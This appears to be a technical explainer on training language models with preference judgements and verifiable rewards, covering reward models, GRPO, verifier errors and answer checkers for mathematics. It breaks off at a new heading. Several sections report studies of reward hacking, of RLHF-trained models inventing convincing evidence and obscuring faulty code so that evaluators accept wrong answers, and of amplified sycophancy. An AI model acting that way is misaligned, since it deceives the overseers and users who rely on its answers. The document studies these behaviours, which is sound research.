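# Verifiable rewards, tool checks and expert audits for factual and mathematical tasks

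## How models are trained on judgements and on checks

A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from testing whether a language model's answer is correct. For a mathematics problem, the test may compare the model's final number with an answer key. For a programming task, it may run the model's code and check the output. Developers also use an older signal, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. Both signals are part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

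A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. This gives it broad knowledge, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting how a web page continues is a different task from doing what a user asks. Reinforcement learning brings the model closer to doing what users ask. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more probable. The hard part is deciding how to assign the reward.

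### Scores from comparisons

Most requests have no fixed test of correctness. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a letter of condolence is good, but most people can say which of two letters they would rather receive. In a preference judgement, a person or a model picks the better of two answers without such a test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people short clips of video games and simulated robots. They found that in some domains comparisons were easier to give than numerical scores and just as useful for training.

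Reinforcement learning still needs a number for each answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts choices into numbers. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends on the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

In a Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no fixed value that marks an answer as correct.

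A reward model is a model that learns to produce these scores from preference judgements. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, made theirs from a version of the language model GPT-3 by removing the layer that predicts the next token and having the network output a single number. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. For every pair, training reduces the quantity

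$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

where *w* is the answer the contractor preferred and *l* the other one. If the reward model puts the preferred answer one point ahead, this loss is 0.31. If it puts the preferred answer one point behind, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the order the contractor chose. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues fitted reward models to some contractors' choices and tested them on the choices of others, accuracy was 69.6%, not far below the rate at which the people agreed among themselves.

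The policy then trains against the reward model. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the algorithm tries to maximise

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_start is the answer's probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that model. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the starting model incurs a penalty of 2.3β. The penalty is needed because a reward model reproduces its judges' judgements imperfectly. Without it, training will eventually favour answers that score well for bad reasons. This is one form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that does not achieve the intended task.

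Comparing answers to pick the best one does not test whether any of them is true. Lambert notes in his textbook chapter *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. A contractor who sees two faulty derivations still picks one, and may not notice the faults.

### Rewards from checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer by testing whether it is correct. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) kept the rest of the objective, including the drift penalty, and gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 prompts consisted of school word problems, competition mathematics and instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as starting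 every sentence with a given letter.

In each round of training, the policy receives a problem and writes several separate answers. The verifier checks each one and returns 1 or 0. The algorithm then raises the probability of the answers that passed and lowers that of the rest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a typical version. The model had to put its final mathematical answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could find it, and a compiler ran its programs against prepared test cases. The model received a second reward, of equal weight, for enclosing its reasoning in the right tags. The reasoning itself was not checked, so a lucky guess received the same reward as a sound derivation.

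How far should each probability move? PPO, the algorithm that both Ouyang and colleagues and the Tülu 3 team used, relies on a second network that predicts how much reward to expect, so that an answer counts as good only when it beats the expectation. That network is typically about as large as the policy and takes a lot of memory. DeepSeek's researchers removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO takes the average reward of several answers to the same question as the expectation. Each answer's advantage, the number that decides the direction and size of the push, is

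$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *r* is the answer's own reward, μ the average reward in its group, and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Take eight answers, of which two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Other splits of eight give these values:

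| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. The top and bottom rows matter most when choosing training problems. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. (The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it.) Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes, and that DAPO,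 a variant of GRPO, filters them out.

This can waste a lot of computing. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight answers has only about an 8% chance of containing a success. That chance rises to 15% with 16 answers, the number used in *DeepSeek-R1*, and to 47% with the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*. If the policy solves the problem once in four tries, 90% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures.

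GRPO can use rewards from a verifier or a learned reward model, and its formula works the same way with either. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model.

### When the verifier is wrong

If one of the two accepted answers in the group of eight is wrong, it still gets +1.73, the same as the right one. As Gupta and Joshi observe, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, so a builder needs terms for the ways a verdict can be wrong. The table shows an invented verifier's verdicts on 100 answers, half of them correct.

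| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 36 true positives | 14 false negatives | 50 |
| Answer is wrong | 4 false positives | 46 true negatives | 50 |

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 36 out of 40, or 0.90. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 36 out of 50, or 0.72. Low precision means that the policy is rewarded for wrong answers, while low recall means that correct answers go unrewarded or, within a GRPO group, count as failures.

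Precision also depends on how hard the problems are. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, marks 1,000 answers to harder problems and only 100 of them are correct, it accepts 72 of the correct answers (72%) and 72 of the 900 wrong ones (8%). Precision drops from 0.90 to 0.50, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing which set of answers it was measured on.

The table also depends on an agreed definition of "correct". Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that some solutions reached the right number through flawed reasoning, and counted these as false positives. A developer who cares only about the final number would call them true positives. Gupta and Joshi treat the definition as a choice the designer should make openly. They also find that the harm to learning depends less on how often a verifier errs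 than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

### Training on a signal and measuring with it

The same verifier can train a model or grade it, but its errors can do more harm in training. During an evaluation the model stays fixed, so a verifier that wrongly accepts one answer in fifty raises the benchmark score by two points and no more. During training, the model learns to produce more of whatever earned a reward, so the share of wrongly accepted answers can grow well beyond one in fifty.

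Using a verifier to pick the best of several answers can also exploit the verifier's mistakes, even though the model does not change. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one that their verifier rated highest. When they tested larger numbers of solutions, accuracy rose up to about 400 per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the wider search finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

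Rising reward during training is therefore poor evidence of a better model. Lambert and colleagues used one set of benchmarks to make decisions and did not look at scores on a second set until the models were finished. On the first set, RLVR raised their smaller model (8 billion parameters) from 84.3% to 87.6% on school word problems, but the average across all subjects rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Some runs reached 89.4% on the word problems but tended to do worse elsewhere, so the team did not choose them.

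Preference judgements, too, can be used both to train models and to evaluate them. Visitors to the public site Arena compare answers from two models, and the site uses the results to rank the models. Lambert notes that a company that shows its own users two answers may train on their choices or use them only for evaluation.

### From school arithmetic to reasoning models

Checks were first used to choose among answers. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems, and trained verifiers on whether each sampled solution had reached the right final answer. The gain was about what they would have expected from a model 30 times larger. Preference training then took the lead, and the recipe for InstructGPT, the 2022 model of Ouyang and colleagues, became standard. Contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3,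 which had 175 billion parameters. Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024, while acknowledging that others had already trained on answer matching for mathematics alone. *DeepSeek-R1* followed two months later. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned from rule-based rewards with no human demonstrations in post-training, and its score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them. For the same reason, it trained the final R1 model with preference rewards only on general requests, and only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage.

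### The place of RLVR in late 2026

Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, according to Gupta and Joshi. Its exact share of training is harder to determine because the available figures cover reinforcement learning as a whole. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compares the processor time developers spent on reinforcement learning and on pretraining, the initial stage of text prediction. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as much time as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1 and more than 1.7 times as much for Beam, which Reflection AI introduced in October 2026. For Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines introduced in November, he estimates about 4 times as much.

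Lambert also reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. Measuring by processor time somewhat overstates reinforcement learning's share, since much of that time goes into generating answers, which uses the chips less intensively than pretraining does. Some of the post-training and reinforcement learning total still goes to training on preferences. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, lists human preference and safety signals alongside task-specific feedback in a single course of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1.

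## Why preference judgements miss errors

A rater can pick the better of two answers in about a minute. Checking whether either answer is true may take far longer, because the rater has to look up each claim separately. Raters who are short of time, or who earn a fixed sum per comparison, instead judge by easily visible features such as length, layout, fluency and a confident tone. These features are often a fair guide to quality, but a wrong answer can have all of them.

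### A worked example

Suppose a rater compares two answers of 20 factual claims each. Every claim in the first answer is true, and one claim in the second is false. The rater has time to check five of the second answer's claims, picked at random, and so finds the false one 25% of the time. Whenever that happens, the accurate answer wins. Otherwise the two look equally good and the rater in effect tosses a coin. The accurate answer's chance of winning is

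$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

A 62.5% win rate is a noisy signal but a usable one, since the noise averages out over many comparisons. Now suppose that the inaccurate answer is better written, and that raters who find no error prefer it 70 to 30. The accurate answer's chance becomes

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.475$$

The accurate answer now loses more often than it wins, and collecting more votes makes it lose even more often. If five raters each check their own random sample of five claims and then vote, the majority picks the accurate answer only 45% of the time. In 76% of cases at least one of the five has found the false claim, but the others can outvote that rater.

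When the rater checks six claims instead of five, the accurate answer wins 51% of the time. The rater has to check 18 of the 20 claims to raise that above 90%. A reward model trained on the original five-claim verdicts would learn the raters' mistake. It would score the accurate answer 0.10 points below the wrong one, which is the gap the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a 47.5% win rate.

### What raters notice

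Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how much weight human raters give to errors. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The separation matters because looking for errors changes how people score a text. When the first group also gave overall scores, these followed the errors more closely than the second group's scores did.

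A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the second group's scores. Refusals lowered them the most. Factual errors, and passages that misrepresented the material in the prompt, lowered them much less. Part of that gap may arise because the crowdworkers who marked factual errors missed many of them. They agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). They also tended to mark an answer as less factual when it belonged to a different prompt, although being off topic does not make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and let it influence every other judgement.

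A second experiment varied the models' tone with hidden instructions to answer either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully marked a subset themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
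|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were the most accurate by the crowdworkers' count but the least accurate by the researchers' count. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned twice as much per pair as the people who only gave scores, so they were not simply giving a vague overall impression. The researchers concede that their marks are not a neutral standard, but a bias would have to be large to produce a reversal like this. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

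Assertive answers also scored better overall. A third group rated how assertive each answer was, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores. This could be because an assertive tone makes an answer seem better, or because a good answer comes across as more assertive.

People voting in ordinary use are similarly tolerant of mistakes. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers on 29 properties, and the study estimated how much each property changed the chance of winning. Between otherwise equal answers, people chose the one with fewer severe errors an estimated 63% of the time. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor errors, which is no better than chance. When GPT-4-Turbo picked the winner, the figures were 76%, 58% and 50%, but this comparison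 favours GPT-4-Turbo because it also labelled the errors. People also disliked answers that admitted the model's limits, so rewarding their preferences would discourage a model from admitting that it does not know something.

### Citations that nobody opens

Citations should make checking easier, since the rater can click on a link instead of searching for a source. But a rater can also treat them as a sign of quality without clicking. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by models with web search. They added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how strongly having more of each feature than the competing answer was associated with winning. Longer answers and answers with more citations did better.

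For about 800 conversations, a language model also read each cited page and classified it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. A one-unit lead on either measure would turn an even contest into roughly a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. If most voters had opened the links, irrelevant citations would probably have earned much less credit than supporting ones.

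Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is purely correlational. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked, and citations were not randomly added or removed to test their effect.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that expert raters preferred scientific answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total. They analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers in SciArena and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA by annotators with doctoral-level training. Raters in both collections had access to the cited sources, and both showed the same preference. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations went with a fall in an answer's chance of winning of 3.5 percentage points in SciArena and 6.5 points in ResearchQA.

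The ResearchQA raters also penalised mismatched citations, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A mismatch here means a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites, so a reader can spot either without opening a source. The result shows that these raters looked at the references, but not whether they compared the claims with the sources. It too is correlational, and rests on only 169 comparisons between the same two models.

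Model judges (language models that assess answers) did not penalise mismatches as strongly. Hou and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors into the reference lists. Wrong years or scrambled titles cut the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping web addresses between references, so that the links led to the wrong papers, cut it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges could not open the links, so they could judge only the list's appearance.

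Members of the public asking their own questions preferred answers with more citations, while researchers who had the sources at hand preferred fewer, more varied citations. These findings are compatible because the two groups differed in expertise, task and access to sources, but the data can't show which difference mattered. A developer can't assume that adding citations to answers will make raters check them.

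### How well reward models tell right from wrong

A reward model could in principle do better than its raters, because it starts from a language model that already contains a good deal of knowledge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, each prompt comes with four answers, one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows the trained reward model with the highest average score and a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge.

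| Area tested | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Following precise instructions | 66.3% | 61.9% |

The reward model almost never preferred an off-topic answer, but it preferred a wrong answer to the right one on more than a fifth of the mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that judging mathematics depends heavily on being able to do it. These systems date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better in both columns. The bottom row is the most relevant to choosing a signal, because it covers constraints that a few lines of code can check perfectly, such as answering without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues used such code to label the answers.

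Even in school arithmetic, a reward model's scores may not cleanly separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) sampled several answers to each problem in GSM8K, a 2021 set of school maths word problems. They labelled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing its final number with the answer key, then scored it with a reward model. The scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially.

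Overlap between the scores of correct and wrong answers to different problems need not matter, because only the gaps between answers to the same prompt count. But Pukdee and colleagues also found correct answers that scored below wrong answers to the same problem. GRPO would then reinforce the wrong answer more than the correct one. To build a clean test set, they had to discard every pair in which the correct answer did not score at least two points higher.

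### What happens when a model trains on the judgements

A small bias among raters can become a large one in the policy. For the objective given earlier, in which β sets the strength of the drift penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example of the two 20-claim answers, raters picked the wrong one 52.5% of the time, which put it 0.10 points ahead. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.05, training multiplies the wrong answer's odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and the trained policy writes it 88% of the time.

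*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general condition under which training increases one such bias, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. To a first approximation, training on people's preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), increases agreement whenever the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its other answers. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents this increase.

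*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on people. It compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long on average, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

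| Task | Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each problem | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

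Approval rose after training, but correctness hardly changed, and with the Arena reward correctness fell by 1.8 points. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they show the human evaluators' false positive rates. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the missed errors were not due to less effort.

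The programming result is only indirect evidence about preference judgements. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two easy tests. They chose this stand-in because their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming row therefore also shows the risk of using a verifier with too few tests. When they trained models directly on correctness for comparison, those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

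### The disputed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training, the code cut each reading passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In most cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could not work out the right answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they could not recognise the right answer either. Training could therefore only make the arguments sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

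They then corrected the setup for the reading task with the Arena-based reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a policy that could handle longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. When they restored the shortened passages, accuracy was much lower, but it still did not fall as the reward rose. The new model or the added reasoning must therefore account for some of the difference from the original experiment. They did not replicate the human evaluations, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment, although about 30% of the programming problems also exceeded the length limit.

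Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often shortens texts this way and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Their critics answer that the paper mentions neither choice and presents the setup as standard practice.

The human measurements still have some value, because real evaluators accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers and the replication did not test that finding. The claim about the cause is now weaker. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that training produces better arguments for wrong answers when neither the policy nor its judge can consult the evidence. A rater who checks five claims out of 20 is in a similar position. The experiment does not show that preference training has this effect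 when both the policy and the judge have the full text, and the rises of 18 to 24 points are not suitable estimates for ordinary training.

Some independent evidence suggests that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%. On political questions, it also increased vague, hedging language by about 9.8% and unverified claims by about 4.2%. These increases are much smaller than those in the disputed experiment.

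### What preferences are good for

Preference judgements are still useful. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores reflected six of their ten kinds of error, and the other four were so rare that an effect would have been hard to detect. When they included an answer to a different prompt, raters scored it below the competing answer more than 97% of the time. People notice at once when an answer is off topic, repetitive or evasive, and a reward model can learn to detect this too, as the 98.4% score for staying on topic shows.

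For many requests, there is also no better judge than the person who asked. Only 19.3% of the prompts in Search Arena were simple factual lookups; the others asked for things like recommendations, analysis or creative writing. Three experts who reviewed 100 of the votes agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement must come from careless voting, but some arises because only the user knew what the question was for. A checker that tests each claim would not detect that a correct answer is too long or explains the wrong thing.

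Better conditions should also help raters with facts. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a trained and well-paid pool of raters, or carefully combining several raters' judgements. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments varied training or time while holding everything else fixed. The reading task offers a rough comparison. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced its answer key, whereas evaluators with three minutes accepted over 40% of the wrong answers even before the model had trained on any reward.

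A rater given extra time to check all 20 claims in an answer can record which one is false. If the rater is asked only which answer is better, the training data will show only a vote for one answer, which looks the same as a vote for nicer prose.

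## Checking a final answer against a key

When a question has one short correct answer, a program can check the responses, so nobody has to vote on which is better. The developer stores the correct answer (the key), and the program compares each response with it. If the key is 1/2, a program that compares characters will reject 0.5 and 50%, even though they are the same number. Most of the work in an answer checker is recognising correct answers that are written differently from the key.

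### The procedure

The developer starts with a question that has one checkable answer. For example, the key is 1/2 for "A bag holds three red balls and three blue ones. What is the probability of drawing a red one?" A key would not work for "Give an example of an event with probability 1/2" because it could not list every correct response. It also helps to ask for a particular form, such as a fraction in lowest terms inside a box.

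Some training sets keep only questions whose answers are easy to check, such as plain numbers. This may leave a model less prepared for other kinds of answer. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 5,000 questions from such a set and another on 5,000 questions with hard-to-check answers. On a benchmark of questions with hard-to-check answers, the first model scored 53.0% and the second 58.6%, although the two training sets may have differed in other ways.

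The checker first extracts the answer from the response, which may contain pages of working, usually by running a pattern search for the box. Models normally write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, so three correct responses to the question about the bag might contain the boxed strings `\frac{1}{2}`, `0.5` and `50\%`. The search finds nothing if the model left out the box, and it may extract the wrong value if the model boxed an intermediate result. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

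*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes extraction more generally as listing every candidate answer in the response, scoring how well each one fits the question, and keeping the best. The human annotators also needed rules to label untidy responses consistently. If a response states one answer and then derives another, the derived answer counts. If the response breaks off during a final check, an answer already stated clearly still counts. If it keeps switching between answers without settling on one, it is wrong.

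Normalisation then removes differences that carry no meaning. A normaliser typically deletes spaces and trailing punctuation, treats `\dfrac` (the same fraction in larger type) as `\frac`, and rewrites `\frac{1}{2}` as 1/2. No single rule for percent signs suits every question. Converting 50% to 50/100 preserves the value, whereas deleting the sign leaves 50, which is a hundred times too large. But if the question asks for a percentage and the key is 50, the normaliser should delete the sign.

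Finally, the checker compares the normalised answer with the key, usually starting with the test that needs the least computation. A string test compares characters. A number test evaluates both answers and allows a small difference for rounding. A symbolic test uses an algebra program such as SymPy to subtract one expression from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. The results for the three answers, with 1/2 as the key, are shown below.

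| Extracted answer | After normalisation | String test | Number test | Symbolic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | 1/2 | equal | equal | equal |
| `0.5` | 0.5 | different | equal | equal |
| `50\%`, sign converted | 50/100 | different | equal | equal |
| `50\%`, sign deleted | 50 | different | different | different |

None of the three tests can correct a normalisation mistake, as the bottom row shows. The symbolic test matters most for answers that contain variables. If the key is (1 − p²)/3 and the model writes (−p² + 1)/3, the strings differ and neither expression has a single numerical value, but their difference simplifies to zero.

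The program sometimes can't judge a response because the box is missing, the LaTeX is malformed, or the simplification runs past its time limit. The simplest option is to give such responses a reward of 0. This teaches the model to use the requested format if it ignored it, but makes less sense when the answer was readable and the checker crashed. A good checker therefore records "no verdict" separately from "rejected", so that the developer can send the unjudged answers to a second checker. Responses that hit the length limit need their own rule. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising them adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out of training helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

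### How often rules reject correct answers

Checkers built from hand-written rules like these rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often three widely used checkers made each error. They collected responses to questions from four mathematics training sets and one general-science set, and had GPT-4o label each response by comparing it with the key. On a sample of 1,000 responses, its labels agreed closely with those of two people. The table gives results for one reasoning model's responses. The mathematics column averages the four sets.

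| Checker | Recall, mathematics | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 on every mathematics set and at least 0.98 on science. VERL does the worst because it mostly compares strings. The other two can interpret LaTeX, but they still miss some equivalent answers. One rejected response gave n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the key had the binomial coefficient for choosing four things from n. Another gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. A program can match those two only if it takes into account that the question is about an angle.

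Recall was also lower on the responses of reasoning models than on those of weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve, and whose answers the rules fail to match to the key. A checker that works well now may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as models improve.

Xu and colleagues used a model to answer about 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and studied only the 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two other language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The model gave about a million responses in total, so if the checker accepted most of the others,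 it rejected roughly 10% of the correct answers.

The most common cause was a difference in wording. One key was "Any odd number of participants", and the response was "odd". Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as an interval in the key and an inequality in the response. Some of the examples are debatable. Xu and colleagues count 1.3% as a match for a key of 1.27%, which a developer who wanted three significant figures would call wrong. In another case, the key was a rounded 6.46 days and the response was the exact value, 84/13. The designer has to decide how much rounding to allow before anyone can count the checker's errors.

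### The same answer under four configurations

A developer can also test a checker without any model responses. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 keys in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. If a checker rejects one of these rewrites, that is a proven false negative, so nobody has to label anything. The audit covered four configurations, two of which were settings of the same program, Math-Verify.

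| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites given any verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| String, number and SymPy tests in turn | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In a test of 20 answers with a percent sign, the LaTeX setting accepted all 20, while the plain-expression setting and the string normaliser accepted none. Whether an answer such as "50%" is marked correct can therefore depend on a setting that papers seldom report.

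The percentages in the table are not quite comparable, because each covers only the kinds of rewrite that its checker is meant to handle. The string normaliser, for instance, is not designed to reduce fractions. Over all 31,266 rewrites, its acceptance rate falls to about 87%, and the plain-expression setting's rate falls to about 42%.

These figures also don't predict how many correct answers a checker will reject in practice. Math-Verify accepted 93% of the correct mathematics answers in the tests by Huang and colleagues, well above either setting's score here, probably mainly because of the mix of rewrites. About half of the rewrites change only spacing or punctuation, and these account for 93% of the LaTeX setting's failures. That setting accepted about 97% of the other rewrites. Xin acknowledges that real models do not produce all these variants equally often. Still, a full stop should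 never change a verdict, and this is one of the easiest faults to fix.

The configuration that runs string, number and SymPy tests in turn accepted every rewrite on which it returned a verdict, but it crashed on the other 12.7%, including every unreduced fraction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also introduces the problem with an unreduced fraction, 12/36, which a checker may mark wrong because the key is 1/3.

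This configuration was also the only one of the four to accept answers that were off by one. Its number test accepts an answer *a* for a key *k* if

$$|a-k| \le 0.0001 \times |k|$$

For a key of 500 the permitted error is 0.05, so the checker rejects 501. For a key of 10,000 the permitted error is 1, so it accepts 10,001. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker rejected every one with a key below 10,000 and accepted every one with a key of 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate of 16% therefore depends entirely on the share of keys in the test that are 10,000 or more. Comparing whole numbers exactly and allowing a tolerance only for decimals would fix this.

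### Asking a model to compare

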